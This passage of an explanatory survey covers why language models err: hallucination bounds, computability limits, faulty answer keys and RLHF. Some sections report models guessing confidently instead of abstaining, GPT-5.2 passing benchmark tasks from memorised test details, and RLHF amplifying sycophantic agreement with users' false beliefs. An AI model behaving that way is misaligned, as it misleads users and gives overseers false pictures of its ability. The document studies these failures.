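How much more training data helps is also disputed. Under Kalai and Vempala's basic assumptions, the bound weakens as the training set grows, until it no longer implies that the model must make errors. They added an assumption to avoid this. Das and Srivastava do not need this assumption, and conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that still makes new statements. More data can still help by leaving fewer facts unseen. But Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows.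 If facts follow this pattern, the singleton rate will not fall to zero.

According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the bound's relationship between hallucinations, singletons and calibration. Other proofs that hallucination is inevitable rely on the limits of computation rather than on missing facts.

### How often models are wrong or abstain

Post-trained assistants could avoid many errors by abstaining, but they often guess. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. Each assistant gave a different wrong answer, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy", instead of abstaining.

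They also gave four leading models of 2025 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Many of the questions are obscure, such as one about the years when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. In one condition, each model answered once, as normal. In the other, it produced two answers and abstained if it judged them inconsistent. The table shows the results with and without this check. The figures are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

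| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

Without the check, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers to a similar share of the questions, but Gemini was right almost twice as often. About 45% of the answers Claude gave were wrong, compared with 28% of Gemini's.

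The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but also some right ones, so it would lower the score on a test that counts only right answers. Many of the remaining errors are probably ones that a model makes consistently.

The models were also poor at deciding when to abstain. In another condition, the prompt gave a scoring rule that made answering worthwhile only if the model was more than 75% likely to be right. Without the check, all four models scored worse than if they had abstained on every question, so more than a quarter of the answers they gave must have been wrong.

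Newer models have since replaced these four, but reliable figures for them are harder to find. The blog Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, had an accuracy of 57% and a "hallucination rate" of 86% on AA-Omniscience, another factual test. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they cannot both be shares of all questions. The second is probably the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. If so, GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions and abstained on about 6%, which means it gave about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. The blog puts this ratio at about 1.5 because it divides 86 by 57.

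## Limits from logic and computability

No machine can correctly answer every question of certain kinds, even though the available information fully determines each answer. The best-known example is the *halting problem*, the task of determining from a computer program's full text and its input whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can give the right answer in every case. If a perfect halting tester existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the tester on its own text, then loops forever if the tester outputs "stops" and stops if the tester outputs "loops". The tester would be wrong about this program either way, so a perfect tester cannot exist.

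A tester that always answers yes or no must be wrong infinitely often. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. If a tester failed on only 1,000 cases, adding a list of the right answers to those cases would make it perfect. Since a perfect tester is impossible, no finite list of corrections is enough. The proof does not apply to a tester that may answer "I don't know".

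### A question that each system gets wrong

Turing's construction is a form of *diagonalisation*, a method Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) applies diagonalisation to language models. The argument can be pictured as a table with a row for every model on a list and a column for every possible question. The right answer to question 1 is defined as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on.

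| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | no | no | **yes** |
| Right answer, by definition | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once, however long the list is. More training does not change this, because the list has a separate row for each model at each stage of its training.

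Xu and colleagues then strengthen the result for questions that can have more than two possible answers. They define the right answer to question 10 so that it differs from the answers of the first ten models, and they treat every other question the same way. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, model 2 on every question after the first, and every model on infinitely many questions.

They conclude that hallucination is inevitable for any computable language model. Their proof relies on these assumptions and definitions:

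- A model is a program that always finishes and produces an output.
- Every question has exactly one correct output, and some program could produce all the correct outputs.
- The model learns what is correct only from examples of questions with their right answers. It may see any finite number of them.
- A model "hallucinates" if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

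Xu and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean any wrong answer, plausible or not. For each model, they construct a set of right answers chosen so that the model fails to match it, though another program can match it perfectly. They prove that no single model can learn every computable set of answers from examples. They argue that the result applies to real models because their formal world is part of the real one. That step is weak, because nobody chose the right answers to real questions in order to contradict a particular model.

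Their more realistic examples are tasks that take too long. Listing every string of 40 letters that uses only *a* and *b* means writing over a trillion strings, and each extra letter doubles the number. Existing models can do only a limited amount of computing for a prompt of a given length, so they must fail once the strings are long enough. These failures are real but easy to foresee, and a model could reply that the list is too long.

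Xu and colleagues also describe two ways around the theorem. It does not apply to a model that gets information about the right answers from a source other than training examples, such as a database or a calculator. A model can also avoid hallucinating by never answering. Mohsin and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible". The database-and-calculator program that Kalai and colleagues describe never hallucinates, unless "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer.

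### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

A model that is wrong on infinitely many questions can have an error rate close to zero. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets the first 20 questions right and all the others wrong will err about once in a million questions.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, use an example of this kind to reply to Xu and colleagues. They accept the negative result and even strengthen it, by proving that a single set of right answers can defeat every possible model infinitely often. (No program could produce that set of answers, since such a program would itself be a model that never failed.) But they measure errors by their probability:

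error rate = probability that h(S) is not in F(S)

Here S is a question drawn at random from those users ask, h(S) is the model's output and F(S) is the set of acceptable answers. The paper proves that one training method can make this probability as small as one likes, whatever the acceptable answers are and however often users ask each question. The method needs enough training examples, all with acceptable answers, and the training questions must come from the same distribution as the questions users ask later. Working out in advance how many examples are enough also requires some information about how long users' questions tend to be.

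The proof uses a deliberately crude method that memorises every training question with its answer and gives a blank reply to anything new. As the training set grows, the chance that the next question is new shrinks towards zero. Because the method does not assume that answers follow patterns, it can need an enormous amount of data. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows more than 10^28 possible questions of up to 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this and do not recommend the method. They want to show that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the problem is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

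Their reply rebuts that argument, but it doesn't predict the error rate of any actual model. With limited data, the memoriser would fail on new questions at roughly the singleton rate. A low probability of error also gives little protection against someone who chooses the questions, as the Go program's losses to a trained opponent showed.

Tests on the halting problem confirm that a problem can be unsolvable in general without causing many errors in practice. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,328 programs from a software-verification competition and asked whether each program stops on every input. GPT-5's scores imply that it failed to answer correctly for only about 2% or 3% of them.

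In the competition, a correct claim that a program always stops earns 2 points, a false one loses 32, and "unknown" scores zero, so the claim is worth making only if it is more than 94% likely to be right. The models rarely answered "unknown" on their own. When Sultan and colleagues collected ten answers and treated any disagreement as "unknown", the share of "unknown" answers rose from 0.5% to 3% for GPT-5 and from 0.3% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two models would then have come second and third in the competition, behind one specialised program. Weaker models gained much more, with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rising from 225 points to 2,895.

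The test probably overstates the models' ability somewhat, because it contains only programs whose behaviour the organisers already knew. The models also did worse on longer programs. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program might never stop, it produced a valid demonstration only 41% of the time.

### A program that an accurate system cannot approve

If a system may abstain, it can avoid false claims altogether, but Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, show that it must then give something up. Their main example is a system, A, that judges whether programs are *well-behaved*, meaning that they stop on every input. It can answer "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". The theorem, which they published in a revised version in 2026, uses three definitions:

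- A is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. On every problem, it either answers correctly or abstains.
- A is *trusted* by a group of people if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A is *human-level* if, for every problem to which a person has a provably correct solution, A has some chance of solving it too.

No system can be all three. The simplest proof assumes that A always finishes and gives the same answer each time. It uses a program, G, that does the following:

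1. Run A on the text of G.
2. If A answers "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If A answered "well-behaved", G would loop forever and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer. G then always reaches its last step and stops, so G is well-behaved. The answer "not well-behaved" would also be false, so A can only answer "don't know".

People who trust A can assume that it is accurate, and the previous paragraph then proves that G is well-behaved. They have solved a problem that A can never solve, so A is not human-level.

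The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes never finish. In this version, G takes as input a program P and a step-by-step record of A's work on P, instead of running A itself. If the record is genuine and ends in "well-behaved", G runs P on that same input and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise G stops at once. If A is accurate, any program it approves stops, so G stops too. But if A approved G, then G, given its own text and the record of that approval, would have to output "Not" followed by that same output, which is impossible.

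Letting the system report probabilities does not help. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that always finishes and whose stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the true ones. They construct a program that stops with at least 99% probability, but the system must always abstain on it.

The result also holds when the question is whether a program stops within a time limit. For any limit, the same kind of construction gives a program that does not stop in time, and the proof takes a few lines. An accurate system must answer "don't know" about this program unless it runs for almost the whole time limit itself. If the limit is a trillion steps, people who trust the system can replace about a trillion steps of computing with a short argument.

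These results do not set a minimum error rate. The accurate system abstains on G, and abstaining is not a false claim, so its error rate can be zero on every possible program. To achieve this, it must leave some questions with provable answers unanswered, which is the trade-off Turing described in 1947.

The theorem doesn't show how often the system must leave a question unanswered. Adding irrelevant lines to G produces endless variants, but each must contain or describe A in full, and users might never ask about such programs. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also consider training a new system, A′, to answer correctly about G. This works for G, which refers only to A, but someone can then write a new program that refers to A′.

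### Whether mathematicians escape Gödel's theorem

Panigrahy and Sharan adapted their proof from one that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel studied formal systems that can express arithmetic and prove statements from axioms. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) explains his argument. For such a system T, Gödel constructed a sentence that amounts to "This sentence has no proof in T." If T proved the sentence, T could also prove that this proof exists, which would contradict the sentence. So if T is *consistent*, meaning it never proves a contradiction, the sentence has no proof and is therefore true. If T is also *sound*, meaning everything it proves about the whole numbers is true, it cannot prove the sentence false either. Gödel's second theorem adds that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove the formula that normally expresses its own consistency.

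The philosopher John Lucas (1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (1989) concluded that human minds can do something no machine can. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises their argument: people can know that almost any consistent formal system is consistent, but the system itself cannot prove this. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes a later version by Penrose, in which a mathematician supposes that a sound system F captures all of their own reasoning. The mathematician can then infer a truth that F cannot prove, even with the supposition added to F. This contradicts the supposition, so Penrose concludes that no such F exists.

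The argument depends on the mathematician knowing that the system, T, is consistent. Without that knowledge, the mathematician can prove only that *if* T is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and T can prove this too. It is reasonable to assume consistency for simple systems that many people have studied, but much less so for a system complicated enough to reproduce everything a mathematician might think.

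A core objection, which Panigrahy and Sharan trace back to Turing's 1950 paper, is that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound either. Evidence supports this even for experts, since some of the *Annals of Mathematics* theorems that researchers translated into Lean were false as published. If mathematicians sometimes accept false statements, they are not sound systems, and Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think they can do what no machine can.

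People can also face questions that everyone else can answer correctly but they cannot. Suppose someone asks Ann, "Will you answer no to this question?" Yes would be wrong because she didn't say no, and no would be wrong because she did. If she stays silent, the right answer is no, and anyone except Ann can say so, but this doesn't mean that they reason better than she does.

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, also disputes the Lucas-Penrose argument, but by arguing that a formal system can prove its own consistency. Artemov works with Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Its consistency is usually expressed as a single formula stating that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, and Gödel's theorem applies to that formula. Artemov instead describes a procedure that takes any proof in Peano arithmetic and constructs a second proof showing that the first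 does not end in 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can prove that this procedure always works. Artemov argues that this is what the mathematician David Hilbert originally meant by proving consistency.

This is one logician's position, and it contradicts the standard reading of Gödel's second theorem. Artemov also concedes that a trick procedure would meet the same formal requirement. Given a proof of 0 = 1, it could use that contradiction to "prove" whatever it needed. Someone therefore has to judge informally whether a procedure gives real evidence of consistency. Artemov replies that the standard approach needs a similar judgement about which formula expresses consistency.

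### What trusting a system adds

In the theorem about accurate, trusted systems, the people who trust A have an extra premise, that A is accurate. A cannot act on that premise without making it false. In the simple version, if A used its own accuracy to conclude that G is well-behaved and gave that answer, G would loop forever. A different program, B, could take A's accuracy as a premise and answer correctly. Since anyone or anything outside A can have this advantage, the theorem does not show that people reason better than machines. Panigrahy and Sharan write that they are not arguing for the strict superiority of human reasoning.

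Formal logic has a close parallel to developers replacing A with A′. Adding the usual consistency formula to Peano arithmetic produces a stronger system that can prove things the original could not. But the stronger system cannot prove its own consistency formula, and adding that formula produces another system with the same limitation. Artemov describes this sequence of ever stronger systems. Each one gains its extra theorems from a new premise, while the rules of inference stay the same.

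An extra premise helps only if it is true, and the definition of trust doesn't require good reasons. In the simple version, people don't need to trust A, because they can run G once and see whether it stops. In the full version, G has infinitely many possible inputs, so running it can't show that it always stops. If A wrongly approves even one program, whichever it is, that could make G loop on one of those inputs. People who call G well-behaved because they trust A therefore take a risk that A avoids by answering "don't know".

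## Human errors in labels and answer keys

A system that learns from people can also learn their mistakes. Developers train many models on *labels*, the answers attached to examples, such as "cat" for a photograph or 56 for 7 × 8. They also use labels as answer keys when they test a model. Wrong labels are called *label noise*. The harm they do depends on how common they are and whether they follow a pattern.

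### When wrong labels wash out

Suppose ten annotators look at photographs of small animals and label each photograph as showing an insect or not. All ten know that spiders are not insects, but each presses the wrong button 20% of the time, at random. In a majority vote, the right label wins on 96.7% of the photographs, ties on 2.6% and loses on 0.6%. With 100 annotators, the right label would fail to win a majority on fewer than one in a billion photographs.

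A model can learn to classify photographs accurately from one label per photograph, even if a fifth of the labels are wrong. If it is trained on 10,000 photographs of spiders, about 8,000 will be labelled "not an insect". A model that learns what spiders look like can use all 10,000 labels as votes on whether spiders are insects, and can then classify almost every new spider correctly.

Now suppose that nobody presses the wrong button, but seven of the ten annotators believe that spiders are insects. Each spider gets seven wrong labels and three right ones. Adding more photographs, or more annotators with the same mix of beliefs, leaves the ratio at about seven to three. A model that gives the most common label will be wrong about every spider.

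If two in every seven photographs show spiders, both groups of annotators can mislabel 20% of the photographs, one through random slips and the other through the misconception. But with enough data, the error rate of a model trained on the first group's labels approaches zero, while that of a model trained on the second group's approaches 29%. The second model makes more errors than its annotators did because it always gives the label that most of them chose.

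A model can learn the right answer despite random label errors only when the right label remains the most common one and there are enough similar examples. If someone's birthday appears only once in the training text and the date is wrong, no other example can correct it. A large model may also memorise individual wrong labels instead of learning the general pattern.

### How often answer keys are wrong

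Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. A program flagged labels that conflicted with a model's predictions. Five online workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where they judged a sample. The workers confirmed about half of the suspected errors. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, within the 1% to 5% range that Panko gives for simple mental work. The rate was 0.15% for handwritten digits and about 10% for quick drawings.

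Most of the errors were systematic. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the workers rejected about 6% of the 50,000 labels examined. Larger models learned the annotators' mistakes better than smaller models did. They reproduced the wrong labels more often, and they were less accurate on the same photographs when scored against labels that people had corrected.

Tests for language models have similar faults. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked questions from fifteen popular tests. One question described 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were, but the key gave the answer as 2. Other questions were ambiguous or contradicted themselves. The researchers corrected wrong keys, removed bad questions, and counted the errors 24 language models made before and after these changes. The table shows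 the averages for four of the tests.

| Test | Questions checked | Errors per model before | Errors per model after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic in words) | 300 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

About three-quarters of the apparent errors on SVAMP were faults in the test, compared with a tenth on Winograd. The researchers inspected a question only if at least one model disagreed with the key, so they would have missed any wrong answer in the key that every model also gave. Their counts of bad questions are therefore minimums.

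Experts also write faulty questions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that professional mathematicians wrote and reviewed for the research organisation Epoch AI. Earlier second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. In June, it released the update described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12, leaving 338.

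The earlier estimate of one in 20 was far too low, probably because the second reviewers missed most of the errors. A specialist needs several hours to solve a typical FrontierMath problem, so checking one thoroughly is slow. Models that can attempt every problem are useful even if they are sometimes wrong, because people can look for errors where the models' answers differ from the key.

The highest rate comes from an audit of the tasks most likely to be faulty. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks, each based on a real bug that was reported and fixed in a public software project. A model passes a task if its fix passes tests that it cannot see. Three experts had reviewed each task before it entered the collection. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently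 in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task and found serious faults in the tests or task description for at least 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow. One task was to change a program that draws diagrams of code, and its tests required a function called get_annotation. The task description never mentioned that name, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for additional behavior that the description did not specify. For example, one description covered a single mathematical fault, but the tests came from a repair that fixed three.

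OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole collection. The audit would also tend to miss tests that accept wrong programs, because such tests make a task easier to pass.

### How a faulty key hides progress

A wrong answer key limits the score of even a perfect model. If a share w of the key is wrong, and a model's own errors never happen to match the wrong entries, then

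measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − w)

If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. A model with a true error rate of 1% appears to have a rate of about 6%, and one with a true rate of 0.1% appears to have a rate of about 5.1%. The second model makes a tenth as many errors, but its measured error rate is only about 0.9 percentage points lower.

Researchers often stop using a test when scores level off at 90% to 95%, assuming that most of the remaining errors are faults in the key. Vendrow and colleagues found that this practice hides real errors by the models. One Winograd question describes someone who used a pen to stir coffee, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asks what got full of ink. Most of the models chose the pen. On another question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then added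 one more, although there was no remainder. It made this mistake on about 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes. But someone who needs a very low error rate would still have to remove the errors from the test before using it to measure that rate.

On SWE-bench Verified, the 59.4% corresponds to about 82 faulty tasks. A model that solved every other task would score about 84%. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so the tests may have caused part of the slowdown.

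A model can sometimes exceed such a ceiling by knowing the answer key, so a high score on a faulty test may reflect memory instead of skill. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called edit_only, which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's published release notes. All the models OpenAI checked could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions.

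### When a faulty key becomes a reward

Wrong keys do more direct harm when developers use them for training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several answers to a problem, and a program scores each one against a key or by running tests. Training then makes answers that score above average more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a problem with a wrong key. Twelve are right, two contain the same mistake as the key, and two contain other mistakes. The 12 right answers score 0 and the two that match the key score 1, so training pushes the model towards the key's mistake. If no answer had matched the key, all 16 would have scored 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. A typing error in a key therefore usually just wastes the problem, but if the key contains a mistake that the model also tends to make,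 training reinforces it.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model from Alibaba, on 12,769 problems, using wrong answers the same model had produced as the answer keys. Its accuracy was 8% to 10% lower than after training with correct keys, and no better than that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

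Shao and colleagues had earlier reported a loss of less than 5% from keys that were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang reviewed those keys and found that at least 16% were right. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and sometimes the program comparing answers had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. The apparent ability to learn from wrong keys was therefore partly due to right keys being misidentified as wrong.

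The researchers also studied naturally occurring human mistakes. BIRD is a collection of questions in English, each with a database query that should answer it. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples and had to correct 372 of them (62%). Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

Random scoring errors can do much less damage. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on short programming problems. In their main experiment, all the scores for a problem were reversed with probability p, and the program decided afresh each time the model met the problem. Reversing the scores exactly reverses the direction in which training pushes the model. Before some technical adjustments, the average push is therefore

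average push = (1 − 2p) × push from correct scores

When the error rate p is 20%, the average training update still has the right direction and 60% of its strength. At 50%, the updates cancel out on average, so they teach the model nothing useful. The threshold is the same for annotators who press the wrong button at random.

Without noise, the model scored 0.89 out of 1 on 90 separate problems. With up to 20% noise, its score stayed within one percentage point of this result. It fell by about two points at 30% noise and dropped sharply at 40%. These estimates are imprecise, and the true loss at 20% noise could be as large as 2.9 points.

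Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. These judges' errors depend on the program being judged. With a judge of 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the trained model's best score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 when it was trained with real tests. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, it was 0.70. Each judge was used in a single training run, and the smaller one also made more errors, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the errors' pattern from the effect of their number.

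The same caution applies to comparing the two papers. The human errors in BIRD were systematic, but they also affected 62% of the examples, about three times the level of random noise that Qwen3 8B tolerated well. Tolerance for noise also depends on the model and the subject. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, gave models fixed wrong keys for a chosen share of problems. Once half the keys were wrong, performance deteriorated for Meta's Llama on mathematics and for Qwen on puzzles about networks.

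### Learners that surpass their teachers

A model trained only on people's work can make fewer errors than any of those people. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Transcendence* by training small language models to predict the next move in online chess games between players below a certain rating. The models never received the rules or any information about which moves were good.

Suppose ten weak players face the same position. Six find the best move, and the other four each make a different blunder. A model that copies the players' habits exactly will blunder 40% of the time, while one that always plays the most common move will not blunder. Developers can switch between these behaviours by changing the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly it favours its most likely output. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always chooses the most likely move,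 which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model which copies the players' average behaviour cannot beat the best of them, because an average is never higher than its highest member. They also prove that a low temperature removes the errors of a player who usually finds the best move but sometimes moves at random, and those of several players who are each expert in different positions and move at random elsewhere.

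The results matched the theory. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500. Much of the gain came from avoiding bad mistakes in a few important positions. But the model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not play better than those players. The researchers suggest that these players' moves were less varied, so a vote removed fewer errors. In the positions they could measure, moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose.

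This is the chess equivalent of random label noise. If most of the players made the same blunder, the model would make it too. Zhang and colleagues also note that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

A learner can surpass a single weak teacher if it already knows more than the teacher does. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small model label examples and then trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured success by the share of the gap that the larger model recovered:

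gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

When a model at the level of GPT-2, released in 2019, labelled training examples for GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. The proposed explanation is that GPT-4 had already learned what it needed from its original training text, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do, and even faulty labels can do that. An extra training rule that gave weight to GPT-4's own confident answers raised the recovery to nearly 80%.

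The students also copied some of their teachers' errors. They agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, and when the gap in ability was large, long training made them worse. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. The students recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

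Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors, but the larger image models in Northcutt and colleagues' study reproduced more of the annotators' errors. One possible reason is that the students saw relatively few examples. Burns and colleagues also suspect that a small model's errors are hard for a large one to imitate. Human errors may be easier to imitate, because a large model has read so much human writing. If so, the experiments with small teachers make it look easier for a model to surpass human teachers than it is.

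Later theory supports some of these limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and finds that the main limits are the teacher's quality and what training rewards. It also warns against training the student for too long on the teacher's labels. Under certain assumptions, it proves that the student improves on the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The assumptions matter because a student can also disagree with its teacher by making new mistakes.

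### Training without human examples

A learner that never sees human examples has no human mistakes to copy. The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's AI company DeepMind that started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. An earlier version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. It had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), DeepMind reported that after three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat that earlier version by 100 games to 0.

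AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, but it also had a better network design. To separate the two effects, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games. This network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it at Go within a day.

Before each move, AlphaGo Zero used its network to guide a search through possible continuations. The search usually found better moves than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to match the results of the search and to predict the winner, and the improved network then guided a better search.

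This works because Go has exact rules, so a program can generate as many legal games as it needs and determine the winner of each without asking a person. The result is still a noisy label for any single move, since a good move can appear in a lost game, but much of this noise averages out over millions of games.

Training on correct scores does not remove every systematic error. The Go program KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and it still failed to detect when a ring of its stones was in danger. A program that plays only against itself may never face an opponent that exploits such a weakness.

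Language models can also improve greatly through automatic scoring. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, training with correct tests raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.49 to 0.88. Zhu and Kang found that a model trained with correct answer keys for math problems solved more problems within several attempts than before training. This suggests that the training did more than make the model pick its best existing answer more reliably.

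But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, these models have already learned from enormous amounts of human text, and much of the improvement may come from bringing out what they learned there. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on eight mathematics problems, and its accuracy on a standard test rose by 29.7 percentage points. Training on 2,048 problems had produced no larger average gain across two mathematics tests by the same stage. Eight problems can't teach much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the skills it needed.

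Models that lack suitable preparation benefit less. A Llama model trained on the same number of problems gained 10.8 points. Llama models quickly reached perfect scores on small sets of training problems, but often by memorising answers that their written reasoning did not support. Training a Llama base model on worked examples of reasoning beforehand made automatic scoring more effective, and this model still needed those examples.

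Automatic scoring also needs some successful attempts to reward. On the network puzzles, the smaller models failed all 16 attempts at each problem, so Rahman and colleagues had to use larger models. AlphaGo Zero avoided this difficulty because it always played an opponent of about equal strength, and one side won every game.

People still write most of the problems and answer keys. A finished game of Go has a definite winner, but a program can pass its tests and still have faults. Each of the programming problems Plesner and colleagues used had only three tests.

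## Errors added by human ratings and scoring rules

Many requests, such as those for advice or summaries, have no answer key or automated test. Developers can instead ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a model on their choices. This *preference feedback* lets a model learn from judgements that nobody could write down as rules. But the model learns whatever the raters reward, which may include agreeing with a mistaken user or sounding sure without good reason.

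### How people's choices become a training target

The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people choose between pairs of them. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores answers by predicting which ones people would choose. They then train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

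Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this process can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In the usual version, the scores of answers A and B predict people's choices by the formula

chance that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of 0.2 points means that people prefer A about 55% of the time. If the training then works perfectly, the model's new probability of giving an answer is proportional to

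old probability × e^(β × score)

where β is the strength of the training. A larger β means a weaker penalty for departing from the earlier behaviour.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree with it or correct it. The two answers are equally well written, and raters choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.55/0.45)^β. The table shows how often two models would agree with the user before and after training.

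| Strength of training (β) | Agreed 50% of the time before | Agreed 20% of the time before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 23% |
| 5 | 73% | 41% |
| 10 | 88% | 65% |
| 20 | 98% | 93% |

The raters were almost evenly divided, but strong training produces a model that almost always agrees with the user. Similarly, if raters slightly preferred confident answers to cautious ones, the model would almost always sound confident. Collecting more ratings would not help, because this preference is a bias and not noise. Random slips by raters would only bring the scores for the two kinds of answer closer together.

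Whether training makes agreement more or less common depends on how strongly raters prefer one answer to the other, as well as which one they usually prefer. Suppose raters prefer agreement to correction 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because agreeing there is dangerous. Agreeing answers would then score about 0.28 points less than corrections on average, so gentle training would make agreement rarer.

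Stronger training can reverse this effect if a few agreeing answers score extremely well. For example, if every correction scores 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −1 and the other 5% score 3, corrections still have the higher average score. A developer who checked only the averages would therefore expect agreement to become less common. It does at β = 0.5, but at β = 1 it becomes more common, because the model has learned to write the few agreeing answers that score 3.

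### Answers that please or persuade

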